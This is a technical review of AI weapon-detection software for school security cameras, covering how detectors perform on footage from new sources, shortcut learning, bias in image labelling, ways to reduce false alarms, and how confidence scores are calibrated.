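Film clips and web pictures tend to show guns large and well lit. To measure how much this matters, Salazar González and colleagues recorded volunteers carrying guns in a mock attack past three working security cameras at the University of Seville. They trained a detector on footage from two of the cameras and tested it on footage from the third, at a building entrance.

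| Training images | Test images | AP50 |
|---|---|---|
| Web pictures | Other web pictures from the same collection | 88.1 |
| Web pictures | Entrance camera | 11.2 |
| Web pictures and the other two cameras | Entrance camera | 36.6 |
| The same, after a first round on computer-generated scenes | Entrance camera | 40.8 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.99, the detector trained on web pictures found only 82 of the 1,513 weapons at the entrance. The comparison is a little unfair, since the web pictures showed handguns and about a quarter of the weapons at the entrance were rifles. But even if all 82 finds were handguns, the detector missed more than nine in ten of the handguns. The weapons were not especially small either, as most filled an area between 32 by 32 and 96 by 96 pixels, well above the 13 pixels of a pistol at 15 metres.

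Footage from the same university, though from different cameras, more than tripled the score. The best model still found only 250 of the 1,513 weapons at the 0.99 threshold. A lower threshold would have found more weapons but also produced more false detections. In 20,260 frames without a gun, taken from an ordinary day at the same entrance, the best model made 209 false detections even at 0.99, on objects such as bicycles, phones and keys. At two frames per second, that rate would produce about 74 an hour from one camera. Many would be repeats of the same object, so there would be fewer separate alerts, but a school with thousands of cameras could not manage a rate anywhere near that.

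### Testing on footage from somewhere else

The Seville experiment used one detector and one test camera. Yellapragada and colleagues compared five detectors on three sources of surveillance images. Two of the sources, from Monash University and the Seville mock attack, were staged. The third, UCF-Crime, consists of footage of real robberies and shootings, recorded at only 320 by 240 pixels. They first trained and tested each detector on the same source, then trained it on two sources and tested it on the third. The table gives the best handgun score among the five detectors.

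| Test footage | Average handgun size | AP50, trained on the same source | AP50, trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monash, staged | 25 pixels | 91.7 | 61.2 |
| Seville, staged | 47 pixels | 48.9 | 27.3 |
| UCF-Crime, real | 16 pixels | 57.4 | 11.7 |

On real crime footage, the best score fell from 57.4 to 11.7 when the detectors had trained only on staged scenes. The two scores are not fully comparable, because the higher one comes from 185 images that the researchers had set aside and the lower one from all 1,616. The 57.4 would also be too high if frames from the same robbery were in both the training and the test images. These differences could explain part of the gap, but hardly a fivefold drop, especially as scores also fell on the other two sources.

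Grainy, low-resolution video seems to have made the detectors less accurate in general, not just on tiny handguns. The same detectors also missed people, who averaged 79 pixels in the UCF-Crime images. Scores for people were 86 or higher with training on images from the same source, but between 16 and 64 without it. This kind of mismatch between training and test images, called covariate shift, can cause misses as well as false alarms.

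Size also doesn't explain the Seville results, where the handguns were the largest but the scores with same-source training were the lowest. The researchers suggest that these images contained too few handguns to learn from and too many similar objects, such as knives and torches. They had also labelled rifles and shotguns as background, so a detector lost points for flagging a rifle, even though any school would want that alert. The Seville scores therefore probably understate how useful the detectors would be.

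Staged gun footage did not give detectors a good starting point for training either. The researchers took five detectors already trained on the two staged sources and trained them further on UCF-Crime. Four did worse than the same detectors did when they started from general photographs of everyday objects, and the fifth did equally well. A detector for a real camera may therefore benefit less from a large collection of gun pictures than from a modest number taken by similar cameras.

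The benchmark also marks images with occlusion, blur or similar objects. On the 34 UCF-Crime images with a partly hidden handgun, the detector that had scored 57.4 overall fell to 23.3, while another fell from 56.7 to 44.1. With similar objects, the best Monash score fell from 91.7 to 73.8. But on the Seville images, most detectors scored about the same with similar objects as without, and some did better on occluded handguns than on the full set. Each group has only 17 to 109 images, so chance could explain several of these differences, and the benchmark is too small to rank the three difficulties.

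### Where performance stands in 2026

Scores on researchers' own images are now high. *City Sentinel* (2026) cites earlier YOLO systems with an mAP of 85 to 93 per cent on purpose-built weapon datasets. *Real Time Multi-Class Weapon and Physical Aggression Event Detection Using YOLO26*, which tests a newer YOLO model, reports a precision of 0.954 and a recall of 0.913 on a public dataset and one built by its researchers. These figures should be compared with the 88.1 that Salazar González and colleagues obtained on web pictures, rather than with the CCTV-Gun results, because the training and test images came from the same collections. A school needs to know how well a detector works at an entrance that was not in its training images, which these scores do not measure.

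In newer work on harder footage, Das and colleagues trained YOLOv11 on still pictures of guns and tested it on staged full-HD video. It reached an average precision of 81, far better than the cross-source results of 2020 and 2023, although the video came from a controlled setting. They raised the precision to about 86 by first sorting whole videos into "gun" and "no gun" and running the detector only on the first group. The system still made some errors, including mistaking similar objects in people's hands for guns.

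The sorting step did worse on real crimes. Several versions classified every staged video correctly, but on UCF-Crime the best was right 92 per cent of the time, and another version that had been perfect fell to 76 per cent. Both had trained on part of the UCF-Crime footage, so they would probably have done even worse on footage from an entirely new camera. The set also contained only 100 videos, half of them with guns, and a quarter were for testing, so a few different results would change the percentages considerably.

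Other object detectors also lose accuracy on unfamiliar footage. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) state that object detectors often do well on data like their training data and degrade sharply on a different benchmark. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of the problem, describes what goes wrong at each stage of a detector. New footage can keep the detector from proposing a box around the object. It can also make the features of different classes harder to tell apart, or make confidence scores an unreliable guide to whether a detection is correct. If a gun detector proposes no box around a gun, it misses the gun, and no change of threshold can fix that. The other two failures can cause false alarms as well as misses.

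Training on footage from the customer's own cameras is the obvious remedy, and the Seville results support it, but the training may need repeating. Justad (2026), in a thesis with the camera maker Axis, found that detectors adapted to a summer scene performed worse in winter than unadapted ones. A school that has its system tuned in August should check it again in winter, when students arrive in dark coats under artificial light.

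*A Multi-Task Deep Learning Framework for Real-Time Intelligent Video Surveillance* (2026) describes a weapon detector trained from scratch because its researchers found no public model robust enough for surveillance. Commercial products may be better, since vendors can learn from years of customers' video, but vendors have not published scores on a shared test such as CCTV-Gun that would show this.

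Vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text and can answer questions about an image, might improve on all of these detectors by using more of the scene. A model that recognises a band rehearsal could assign a lower probability to a student holding a rifle. None of the five detectors in CCTV-Gun was a vision-language model, and published results for such models on surveillance footage of guns are hard to find. Vision-language models would have the same limit on detail as any other network, and many of them also shrink large pictures before processing them.

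A school district can test its own system without waiting for a better benchmark. With the building empty and the police informed, a staff member could carry a replica pistol, and then a phone, past each type of camera at 5, 10 and 15 metres, by day and by night. The share of pistol passes that raise an alert would give the system's recall, and the share of phone passes that do so would give its false alarm rate for phones, both under the district's own cameras and lighting.

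## What training teaches the network to treat as a gun

In training, a network receives a picture with its correct label, assigns a probability to each possible label, and adjusts its internal weights to reduce its error. A common measure of the error is the cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the correct label. Nothing in this formula refers to the gun itself, so if the way a person stands predicts the label, the network can lower its loss by learning the stance.

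Suppose a training set has 1,000 pictures of people with pistols and 1,000 of people without. An outstretched arm appears in 950 of the pistol pictures and 50 of the others. A network can be right 95 per cent of the time without using what is in the hand, by scoring every picture with an outstretched arm 0.95 and every other picture 0.05. Its average loss is 0.20, compared with 0.69 for scoring every picture 0.5, so the arm alone removes about 70 per cent of the loss. The remaining errors push the network to learn something about pistols, but an outstretched arm still raises the score, and students in a school stretch out their arms all day to point, take photographs and hand each other things.

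Researchers call this shortcut learning. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) defines it as relying on superficial cues that fit the training data but fail when conditions change. An ordinary accuracy test may not reveal it. If the test pictures come from the same collection as the training pictures, an outstretched arm predicts a pistol in both, and the network gets a high score.

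### Posture and grip

Some evidence suggests that gun detectors learn to recognize how people hold guns. In *Object Detection Binary Classifiers methodology based on deep learning*, Pérez-Hernández, Tabik and colleagues (2020) examined the false alarms of a pistol detector that Olmos, Tabik and Herrera had built from web pictures in 2017. The detector mistook knives, phones, banknotes, purses and cards for pistols, and the researchers concluded that it treated the way people hold a pistol as a key feature of the pistol.

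They inferred this from the errors and did not test it directly. A phone can look like a pistol in a blurred picture however it is held. But a banknote is flat and flexible and looks little like a pistol, so the hand is a plausible explanation for that error. A direct test would show the detector an empty hand in the same grip, and then a pistol lying on a table. If the empty hand scores higher than the pistol, the detector has mostly learned to recognize hands rather than guns.

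Clothing could have the same effect. If soldiers carry many of the rifles in a training set, camouflage may raise the score for "rifle". This could have contributed to the clarinet alert in Florida.

### Texture, outline and setting

Much of the research on shortcuts uses ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs on which many networks are first trained. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the surface, they matched the shape 96 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and 17 per cent for VGG-16, the network inside the 2017 pistol detector.

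The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, which made surface patterns useless as a clue. Its share of shape choices rose to 81 per cent, but its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76 to 60 per cent. Training on both kinds of picture, with a final round on ordinary ones, avoided that loss and raised an object detector's average precision from 70.7 to 75.1. The network trained only on repainted pictures also performed better under most distortions, but not under blur, which is a drawback for use with security cameras.

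Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the second object's texture covered the background of the mixed pictures, which gave texture an advantage, and that the human participants answered by clicking on icons of outlines, which favoured shape. They removed one kind of information at a time, rather than making the two compete, and measured how much accuracy remained. With texture smoothed away, ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy. When they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the outlines of an object's parts, ResNet-50 kept only 28 per cent, while people kept 76 per cent.

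The 80 and 28 per cent figures are not quite comparable, because by the researchers' measurements the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the shuffling removed more than four-fifths of the shape. The gap between people and the network is more convincing, because both saw the same shuffled pictures. Better training narrowed that gap, and a newer version of ResNet-50 kept 62 per cent. Several compact networks, including the MobileNet family, still depended heavily on local outlines, and compact networks are the most likely to run on a small computer near a camera.

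Both studies used photographs in which the object is large. A pistol 13 pixels long shows hardly any texture, so a preference for texture probably explains few false alarms at a distance. Dependence on local outlines explains them better, since a short straight edge sticking out of a fist could count as a barrel even if nothing else about the object resembles a gun.

A network can also learn to use the setting as a shortcut. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, report that a commercial image service labelled a cow in a pasture "cow" with 99 per cent confidence but did not include "cow" in its top five labels for a cow on a beach. To measure the effect, they trained a classifier on pictures from ten wildlife cameras in the American Southwest and tested it on pictures of the same species from those cameras and from nine others in the region.

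| Pictures | Error at the training cameras | Error at new cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Whole frame | 19% | 41% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8% | 20% |

Cropping out most of the background roughly halved the errors, but the error rate was still more than twice as high on new cameras as on familiar ones. So the background explains only part of the problem, and camera angle and lighting probably explain some of the rest. Gun detectors lost accuracy on new cameras in much the same way.

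Newer training methods have reduced this kind of error but not eliminated it. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used bird pictures in which each type of bird usually appears against a particular background, and found that a conventionally trained network often focused on the background. Adding guidance from a language model during training shifted the network's focus towards the bird and improved its accuracy. This works best when someone already knows the misleading cue and can build a test for it, as the makers of the bird pictures did.

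Classifiers can mislabel ordinary, unedited photographs. ImageNet-A is a test set of such photographs, selected because a standard network got them wrong. Because of this selection, the set can show that these errors occur but not how common they are. Athalye and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern designed to make a classifier label it a rifle.

### The thermometer test and unequal errors

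Skin colour can affect the label too. AlgorithmWatch's *Google apologizes after its Vision AI produced racist results* describes two tests, in spring 2020, of Google Vision Cloud, which labels pictures automatically. In one, the service gave the label "gun" to a picture of a dark-skinned person with a hand-held thermometer and "electronic device" to a similar picture of a light-skinned person. The two pictures differed in other ways, so skin colour might not have been the cause.

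The second test was better controlled because it used a single picture and changed only the colour of the hand. The service labelled a picture of a dark-skinned hand holding a thermometer "gun". With a salmon-coloured overlay on the hand, the label became "monocular". Kayser-Bril's *Image classification algorithms at Apple, Google still push racist tropes* gives the second label as "tool", but "gun" disappeared in both accounts.

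Google apologised, and within days the service no longer labelled the picture "gun". The company said it had found objects mislabelled as firearms "across a range of skin tones" and no evidence of systematic bias. Agathe Balayn, a doctoral researcher at Delft University of Technology, tested several more pictures and thought the service might be inaccurate without being statistically biased. The overlay test shows that hand colour changed the label of one picture, but not how often this happens or whether the errors mainly affect dark-skinned people.

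Google responded by adjusting the confidence scores so that the label "gun" appears only when the score is very high. This makes the error rarer, but it doesn't necessarily change which features the network associates with guns. If a dark hand still raises the score for "gun", but not above the threshold, the error could reappear with another object. A higher threshold does little harm to a photo-labelling service, but it makes a gun detector miss more guns.

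Software with no information about race could still make more errors about one group if there is low contrast between a hand and the object in it, or if the training pictures associate dark skin with weapons. AlgorithmWatch favours the second explanation and suggests that dark-skinned people probably appeared more often in violent scenes, but nobody outside Google could check. Even a network that treats everyone alike can burden one group more if a district has more cameras, or worse lighting, in the schools that group attends.

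Researchers could test the inspector general's finding that Omnilert's software shows no bias. They would use photographs of people with darker and lighter skin holding the same harmless objects in the same poses, and compare how often the software flags each group.

Suppose the software is tested on 2,000 matched pairs of pictures, and it flags only the darker-skinned person in 25 pairs and only the lighter-skinned person in 10. If skin colour made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in 60, so the result would be fairly strong evidence of unequal error. The pictures need to show many different people, because if all 2,000 pairs showed the same two volunteers, the difference might be due to their sleeves rather than their skin colour.

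This test may produce too few false alarms to compare the groups. With one false alarm per thousand pictures, 100 pictures of each group would probably produce none, so finding no difference would mean very little. Comparing scores instead of alerts solves this, since every picture has a score. The tester should then repeat the test with replica guns, because a network that performs worse on dark hands could also miss more guns in them.

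The vendor could run such a test, and a buyer could demand it. The need extends beyond schools. *Unchecked use of computer vision by police carries high risks of discrimination* (Kayser-Bril, April 2020) counted 11 local police forces in Europe that used software to analyse surveillance video automatically, and reported that the authorities were ignoring the risk.

### Training on look-alike objects

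The most direct remedy is to train the network on the objects that fool it. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues collected 5,680 pictures of pistols, knives, phones, banknotes, purses and cards. They gave each type of harmless object its own label instead of grouping them all under "background".

The system first uses a detector to mark every region that scores above a chosen threshold for any of the six objects. Then 15 classifiers, one for each pair of objects, vote on what the region contains. For example, one decides between pistol and phone, and another between phone and purse. Each has a narrower task than a single classifier that must separate all six.

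On close-up test pictures, the system mistook only 8 of 406 harmless objects for pistols and recognised 289 of 294 pistols. Most of the improvement came from better training pictures. A single six-way classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 79.9 to 91.1 as the researchers added pictures from a good camera and from security cameras and removed blurred ones. Pairwise voting raised it only to 93.4.

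The researchers also tried the system on four videos from an office and an entrance hall. These are the total errors across all four, using the voting rule that performed best at the lowest threshold.

| Detector threshold | Errors, detector alone | Errors with pairwise voting | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,546 | 1,413 | 45% |
| 50% | 1,357 | 925 | 32% |
| 70% | 1,040 | 787 | 24% |
| 90% | 676 | 598 | 12% |

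Voting helps most when the detector is set to report nearly everything. It helps little at the 90 per cent threshold, and in one video it increased the errors by 17 per cent. It also slows the system modestly, from eight frames a second to six.

The figures count every wrong label, including a purse labelled as a card, so they reveal less about false gun alarms than they seem to. The number of marked regions is the same with and without voting, so the second step only changed labels and never rejected a region. If the detector marked a clarinet, the 15 classifiers would have to label it as one of their six objects, and they might choose "pistol" or "knife".

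New training pictures can also introduce new shortcuts. When the researchers added security-camera pictures, by their count they added 158 pistols, 1,046 harmless objects and no knives. A network could have learned that a grainy picture from above usually shows something harmless, which would lead it to miss weapons on the cameras where it is needed. The researchers later removed many pictures and did not report testing for this effect. To avoid it, a developer who adds a thousand pictures of chip bags from a school's cameras should also add pictures of replica guns from the same cameras.

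Even with a perfectly balanced training set, training the network to ignore a phone also lowers the score of any pistol that looks like it. Developers who report fewer false alarms after adding look-alike objects should therefore also report recall at the same threshold. Otherwise, buyers cannot tell whether the network has become better at distinguishing guns from other objects or just reports guns less often, including real ones.

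### Adding body pose

Although posture can mislead a detector, a shooter's stance can also reveal a gun that is too small or too blurred to recognise. In *Handgun detection using combined human pose and weapon appearance*, Ruiz-Santaquiteria, Velasco-Mata and colleagues (2020) used a program that locates 25 points on each person's body, such as the elbows and wrists. Their system cuts out the area around each hand. One part of the network examines that picture, while another examines a stick figure of the person's pose. A final layer combines the two.

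They compared it with YOLOv3, an ordinary detector that searches the whole frame, and with a version that used the hands but not the pose. The counts below are calculated from the precision and recall they report for two sets of 300 pictures.

| Method | YouTube: guns found (of 297) | YouTube: false detections | Monash: guns found (of 300) | Monash: false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole frame (YOLOv3) | 177 | 46 | 54 | 9 |
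| Hands only | 219 | 6 | 61 | 2 |
| Hands and pose | 249 | 22 | 101 | 11 |

Looking only at hands cut the false detections on the YouTube pictures from 46 to 6, partly because the system could no longer mistake something on a wall or a table for a gun. When pose was added, the system found 30 more guns, but false detections rose to 22. In one of these errors, the combination of an object in a person's right hand and the position of the body led the network to detect a gun, although the version without pose classified the same hand correctly.

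A school would probably see a larger increase in false alarms than the test showed. The training pictures came from a film database, a video game and videos of shooting practice, and the examples of hands without guns came from those same pictures. The network therefore had little chance to learn that an unarmed person can raise both arms to take a photograph. Nearly every test picture contained a gun, so the test included few unarmed people whom the system could mistake for armed ones. The researchers expected phones, keys and wallets to cause false alarms and left that problem to future work.

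On the Monash pictures, which came from a source the network had not trained on, adding pose information raised the number of guns found by two-thirds, but the system still missed 199 of 300. It would also miss a pistol in a belt or on a desk, because it examines only hands, and it would fail whenever the first program could not locate the arms.

Pose seems most useful as a reason to look more closely. For example, a camera could zoom in on somebody in a shooting stance and raise an alert only if the closer picture also shows a gun. The stance can then help find a hidden or blurred pistol, but it isn't enough on its own to send the police.

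### Waiting for more frames

A detector that examines frames one at a time can raise an alarm because of a single bad frame. Requiring several detections in a row filters out brief errors such as a glint of light. Olmos, Pérez-Hernández and colleagues (2021), in *MULTICAST*, combined this rule with a second detector, in a system that works as follows:

1. A first detector searches the whole frame and passes on anything that it scores above 0.1 as a handgun.
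2. A second detector of a different design examines only that region. If it confirms the gun in five consecutive frames, the system raises an alarm.
3. A third network predicts from the gun's path where it should appear next. If the first detector loses the gun, the second one searches the predicted place for up to five frames.

The researchers report 80 per cent fewer false alarms with MULTICAST than with the first detector alone. In five short videos without guns, the first detector raised a false alarm in four and MULTICAST in none. This is weak evidence, because a system that raised a false alarm in 45 per cent of such videos would still raise none in five videos about one time in 20. In five other videos that showed a gun, MULTICAST missed one that the first detector had caught.

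The first detector was also easy to improve on, because a single detection in any frame counted as an alarm. The researchers did not test it with a simple rule requiring five detections in a row, which Olmos, Tabik and Herrera had already used in 2017. The results therefore do not show how much of the improvement came from waiting for repeated detections and how much from the second detector.

Requiring five detections in a row before raising an alarm helps less when the same object stays in view, because an error in one frame is likely to recur in the next. A student who holds a phone in a misleading way, for example, usually holds it that way for a while. Suppose the chance of a false detection in any frame is 1 in 1,000, and each false detection has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another. The chance of five in a row starting at a given frame is then 0.001 × 0.9⁴, or about 1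 in 1,500, so the rule removes only about a third of the false alarms. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance would be 1 in 10¹⁵.

Some of MULTICAST's errors came and went from frame to frame, while others persisted on a particular object, such as a drinking glass or a phone. The second detector rejected the glass and the phone, whereas waiting for more frames might not have ruled them out. However, both detectors learned from the same pistol pictures, so they may have learned some of the same shortcuts, which would lead them to make the same mistakes.

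At two frames a second, waiting for five frames delays an alert by about two seconds, much less than the two minutes that reviewers in Baltimore County needed to cancel the Kenwood alert. Waiting longer causes more misses, because a person may draw a pistol and then turn away or put it behind their body before the fifth frame.

### A second, larger model as checker

A vendor could also send images of every suspected gun to a larger vision-language model to identify what the person is holding. The vendor can use a slow, expensive model for this because it examines only the flagged frames. The larger model can also recognise far more kinds of object than a detector trained on pistols and a few look-alikes, so it may correctly label a clarinet.

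The value of using a second model to check the detector's alarms depends on how often the two make the same mistake. Suppose the detector raises 100 false alarms and finds 80 of every 100 visible guns. If the checker passes 10 of the false alarms to the reviewers and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the real guns, recall falls from 80 to 76 per cent. That would be worthwhile for most schools. If the checker responds to the same stance and dark outline as the detector, it might pass 60 false alarms, a much smaller gain for the same fall in recall.

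Burgert and colleagues found that models trained on pictures together with text came closest to human behaviour in their tests, which gives some reason for optimism. But people confirmed the Florida clarinet as a rifle, so even a checker that matched human judgement would sometimes fail.

Large vision-language models also rely on shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) introduced a test of how easily misleading associations cause errors when these models answer questions about real pictures. Further training on artificial examples made the models less susceptible to new misleading associations but lowered their overall performance. The test used general questions, so it does not measure the error rate of gun alerts.

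It is also hard to find out in advance which associations a model has learned. *SPELUNKA* (2026) explains that most methods look for groups of pictures on which a model does badly at a defined task, so they need correct answers to compare with. Because developers do not know beforehand all the biases a model contains, the paper proposes a way to search without a defined task or correct answers. For a gun checker, a vendor could use a practical substitute, which is to run the checker on a large archive of past alerts with known outcomes and count the false alarms it accepts and the real guns it rejects. The vendor should keep those alerts out of the checker's training, since otherwise the result would mostly measure what the checker had memorized.

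Using a second model as a checker can make matters worse if people trust it too much. A reviewer may take agreement between the two models as strong confirmation, even if both reacted to the same stance.

### Why no list of look-alike objects is complete

Any remedy that relies on examples of harmless objects requires someone to think of those objects first. Pérez-Hernández and colleagues chose four. A year later, MULTICAST's first detector mistook a drinking glass for a handgun. The four objects did not include drinking glasses, chip bags or clarinets.

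Training on more kinds of harmless objects would help, but each object can appear in many different pictures. With 50 objects, 10 ways to hold each, 20 camera angles and 5 kinds of light, there are 50,000 combinations. A network does not need to see them all, because it can learn from one combination about similar ones. But a detector trained on bags held by the top may still mistake a crumpled bag with two fingers pressed along its side for a gun.

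Records of past false alarms allow a rough estimate of how incomplete the list is. The statisticians Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a rule that the chance of the next case being of a new kind is about equal to the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. Suppose a district has recorded 1,000 false alarms, and 60 kinds of object have each caused just one. About 6 per cent of the next false alarms should then come from objects that are not on the list. In a district with thousands of alerts a year, unlisted objects would keep causing false alarms. The estimate assumes that the future resembles the past, so it will be too low when people start carrying something new.

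AlgorithmWatch notes that most computer vision systems had trained on very few pictures of hand-held thermometers, which were specialist items until the pandemic brought them into railway stations and airports. A complete list of everyday objects made in 2019 would have been out of date by the spring of 2020. Adding an object to the training data after it causes a false alarm is still worthwhile, but it doesn't help the first person to carry that object past a camera. To avoid that first false alarm, the software would have to recognise that the object is unfamiliar and leave it unlabelled.

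## Why a network can be confident about an object it has never seen

A network's confidence score is a poor indicator of whether an object is unfamiliar. The score depends on how well the object matches one label compared with the others on the network's list, and the calculation doesn't check whether the object belongs under any of them.

### From raw scores to 90 per cent

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, or logit, for each label. Raw scores can be positive or negative, and a function called softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a label *k* with raw score *z*ₖ, the confidence score is

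*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum covers all the labels. Suppose a network with two labels gives a picture a raw score of 3.0 for "gun" and 0.8 for "other". Since exp(3.0) is about 20.1 and exp(0.8) is about 2.2, the confidence score for "gun" is 20.1 / (20.1 + 2.2), or 0.90.

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(3.0) turns this into 1 / (1 + exp(−2.2)), so the result depends only on the difference between the two raw scores.

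| Raw score, "gun" | Raw score, "other" | Difference | Confidence in "gun" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| −5.0 | −7.2 | 2.2 | 0.90 |
| 6.0 | 1.6 | 4.4 | 0.99 |

In the second row, the picture matches the network's patterns for guns badly and its patterns for everything else slightly worse, yet the confidence is the same as in the first row. The third row doubles both raw scores. A developer could do this to every picture by doubling the weights in the last layer. The network would choose the same labels and make the same mistakes, but its confidence would be 0.99 instead of 0.90. A score of 90 per cent, such as the one the Kenwood students allege, can therefore mean that the picture matched the gun patterns better than the others, without meaning that the network is right nine times in ten.

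Many detectors use a sigmoid instead, which converts each label's raw score separately: *p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)). A raw score of 2.2 for "gun" gives 0.90 regardless of the other labels' scores, and a raw score of −5.0 gives 0.007. A sigmoid network can therefore give every label a low score, which helps with an unfamiliar object, but only if the object produces low raw scores. Omnilert has not published its formula, so outsiders cannot tell which calculation would have produced a score of 90 per cent.

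### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks contain a function called ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that such networks become almost certain of some label if the input moves far enough from anything in training. They treated a picture as a list of pixel values and multiplied every value by an increasingly large number.

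1. ReLU follows one straight line below zero and another above it. Convolution and pooling, the other main operations, also consist of straight pieces. The whole network therefore divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries, and within each region every raw score is a linear function of the input.
2. As α grows, the input travels outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and come back to it. Because there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
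3. In that last region, each raw score changes at a constant rate. The label with the highest rate pulls ahead, and its lead grows without limit.
4. Softmax depends only on the lead, so the confidence score approaches 1.

If the raw score for "gun" rises by 0.5 for each unit of α and the score for "other" rises by 0.3, the gap between them is 0.2α, ignoring constants. The network's confidence in "gun" is then 0.90 at α = 11 and 0.99995 at α = 50.

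The theorem applies to networks made of straight pieces in which no two labels have identical weights within a region, a very mild condition. It covers every starting picture except the rare ones for which the two labels whose scores grow fastest are tied. Recent YOLO detectors use a smooth function, SiLU, in place of ReLU, so the proof does not cover them as it stands, although SiLU is close to ReLU for large inputs.

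The theorem also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel values cannot exceed the value for white, so multiplying a photograph's pixel values by 50 does not generally produce a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. A photograph of a clarinet lies within the same range of pixel values as a photograph of a rifle, so we cannot use the theorem to predict how confidently a network will classify the clarinet.

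Their experiments are more relevant to cameras. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of animals and vehicles, and it labelled 91 per cent of the test pictures correctly. They then gave it other pictures, and the last column shows how many of those would pass a threshold low enough to keep 95 per cent of the familiar ones.

| Pictures | Average confidence | Share above the threshold |
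|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds (CIFAR-10 test pictures) | 0.95 | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.80 | 78% |
| Other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.76 | 72% |
| Classrooms | 0.74 | 67% |
| Blurred random noise | 0.83 | 82% |

Confidence was lower on the unfamiliar pictures, so a low score is some evidence that a picture is unfamiliar. But a threshold that rejects only one familiar picture in 20 would accept two-thirds of the classroom pictures. The networks were small by current standards and classified whole pictures, so the percentages may not apply to a gun detector.

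Not every classifier behaves like this. Hein and colleagues also proved that a radial basis function network, whose raw scores depend on how far the input is from its training examples, gives every label nearly equal confidence when the input is far from all of them. With two labels, that means about 0.5 each.

### When a score of 0.9 means nine times in ten

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. Formally, with Ŷ as the predicted label, *Y* as the correct one and P̂ as the confidence score,

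P(Ŷ = *Y* | P̂ = *p*) = *p* for every *p* between 0 and 1.

Of 100 predictions with a score of 0.8, about 80 should then be correct. To measure the gap, researchers usually sort predictions into bins by score and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σₘ (*n*ₘ / *n*) × |accₘ − confₘ|.

Here *n*ₘ is the number of predictions in bin *m*, *n* is the total number of predictions, accₘ is the share of the bin's predictions that were right and confₘ is their average score. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average score of 0.95 and 80 per cent are right, while the other 400 average 0.55 and 50 per cent are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.11.

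To measure a detector's expected calibration error (ECE), researchers can replace accuracy with precision. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) describes two problems with this. A missed object has no score, so the ECE leaves it out, and most of a detector's boxes have scores close to zero. Suppose 9,900 boxes score 0.01 and 1 per cent of them contain guns, while another 100 boxes score 0.9 and only 20 of them contain guns. The first group adds no error and the second adds 0.01 × 0.7, so the ECE is 0.007. That looks excellent, although four in five of the high-scoring boxes are wrong. A buyer should therefore ask for the calibration of detections above the alert threshold, because those are the only ones a reviewer sees.

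*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) made calibration a prominent concern by comparing an old network design with a newer one on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

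The cross-entropy loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the network's score for the correct label, helps to explain this overconfidence. Once a network labels nearly all its training pictures correctly, training can still lower the loss by raising those scores. Raising the score for a correct label from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the loss from 0.105 to 0.010 without changing the label. In one training run, Guo and colleagues saw the test error fall from 29 to 27 per cent while the loss on the test pictures got worse. The network was choosing labels more accurately, but its scores had become a less accurate guide to how often it was right. Deeper and wider networks tended to have larger calibration errors, though the researchers did not claim to have established the cause.

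Their results describe the networks of 2017, and current models can be underconfident instead. *RoboJev* (2026) tested a vision-language model that judges whether a robot has completed its task. The model's ECE was 0.032 on a familiar type of robot. In settings absent from training, it rose to 0.148, and the model's scores were often too low. A gun detector with that fault would miss real guns by scoring them below the threshold.

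### Temperature scaling

The simplest fix is temperature scaling, which divides every raw score by the same positive number *T*, the temperature, before softmax. With *T* = 2, the raw scores of 3.0 and 0.8 become 1.5 and 0.4. The difference shrinks from 2.2 to 1.1, so the confidence in "gun" falls from 0.90 to 0.75. Developers choose the *T* that gives the lowest loss on labelled pictures kept out of training. Guo and colleagues found that this method often worked better than more elaborate ones.

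Temperature scaling never changes which label comes first, so accuracy stays the same, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) notes. It also cannot make a two-label gun detector better at separating guns from phones, because every picture keeps its place in the ranking. If scaling turns a score of 0.90 into 0.75 and the operator lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75 to match, the system raises the same alerts. If the threshold was already 0.80 and the operator leaves it there, false alarms fall, but only because the effect is the same as raising the old threshold to 0.94, and the system would also miss some real guns.

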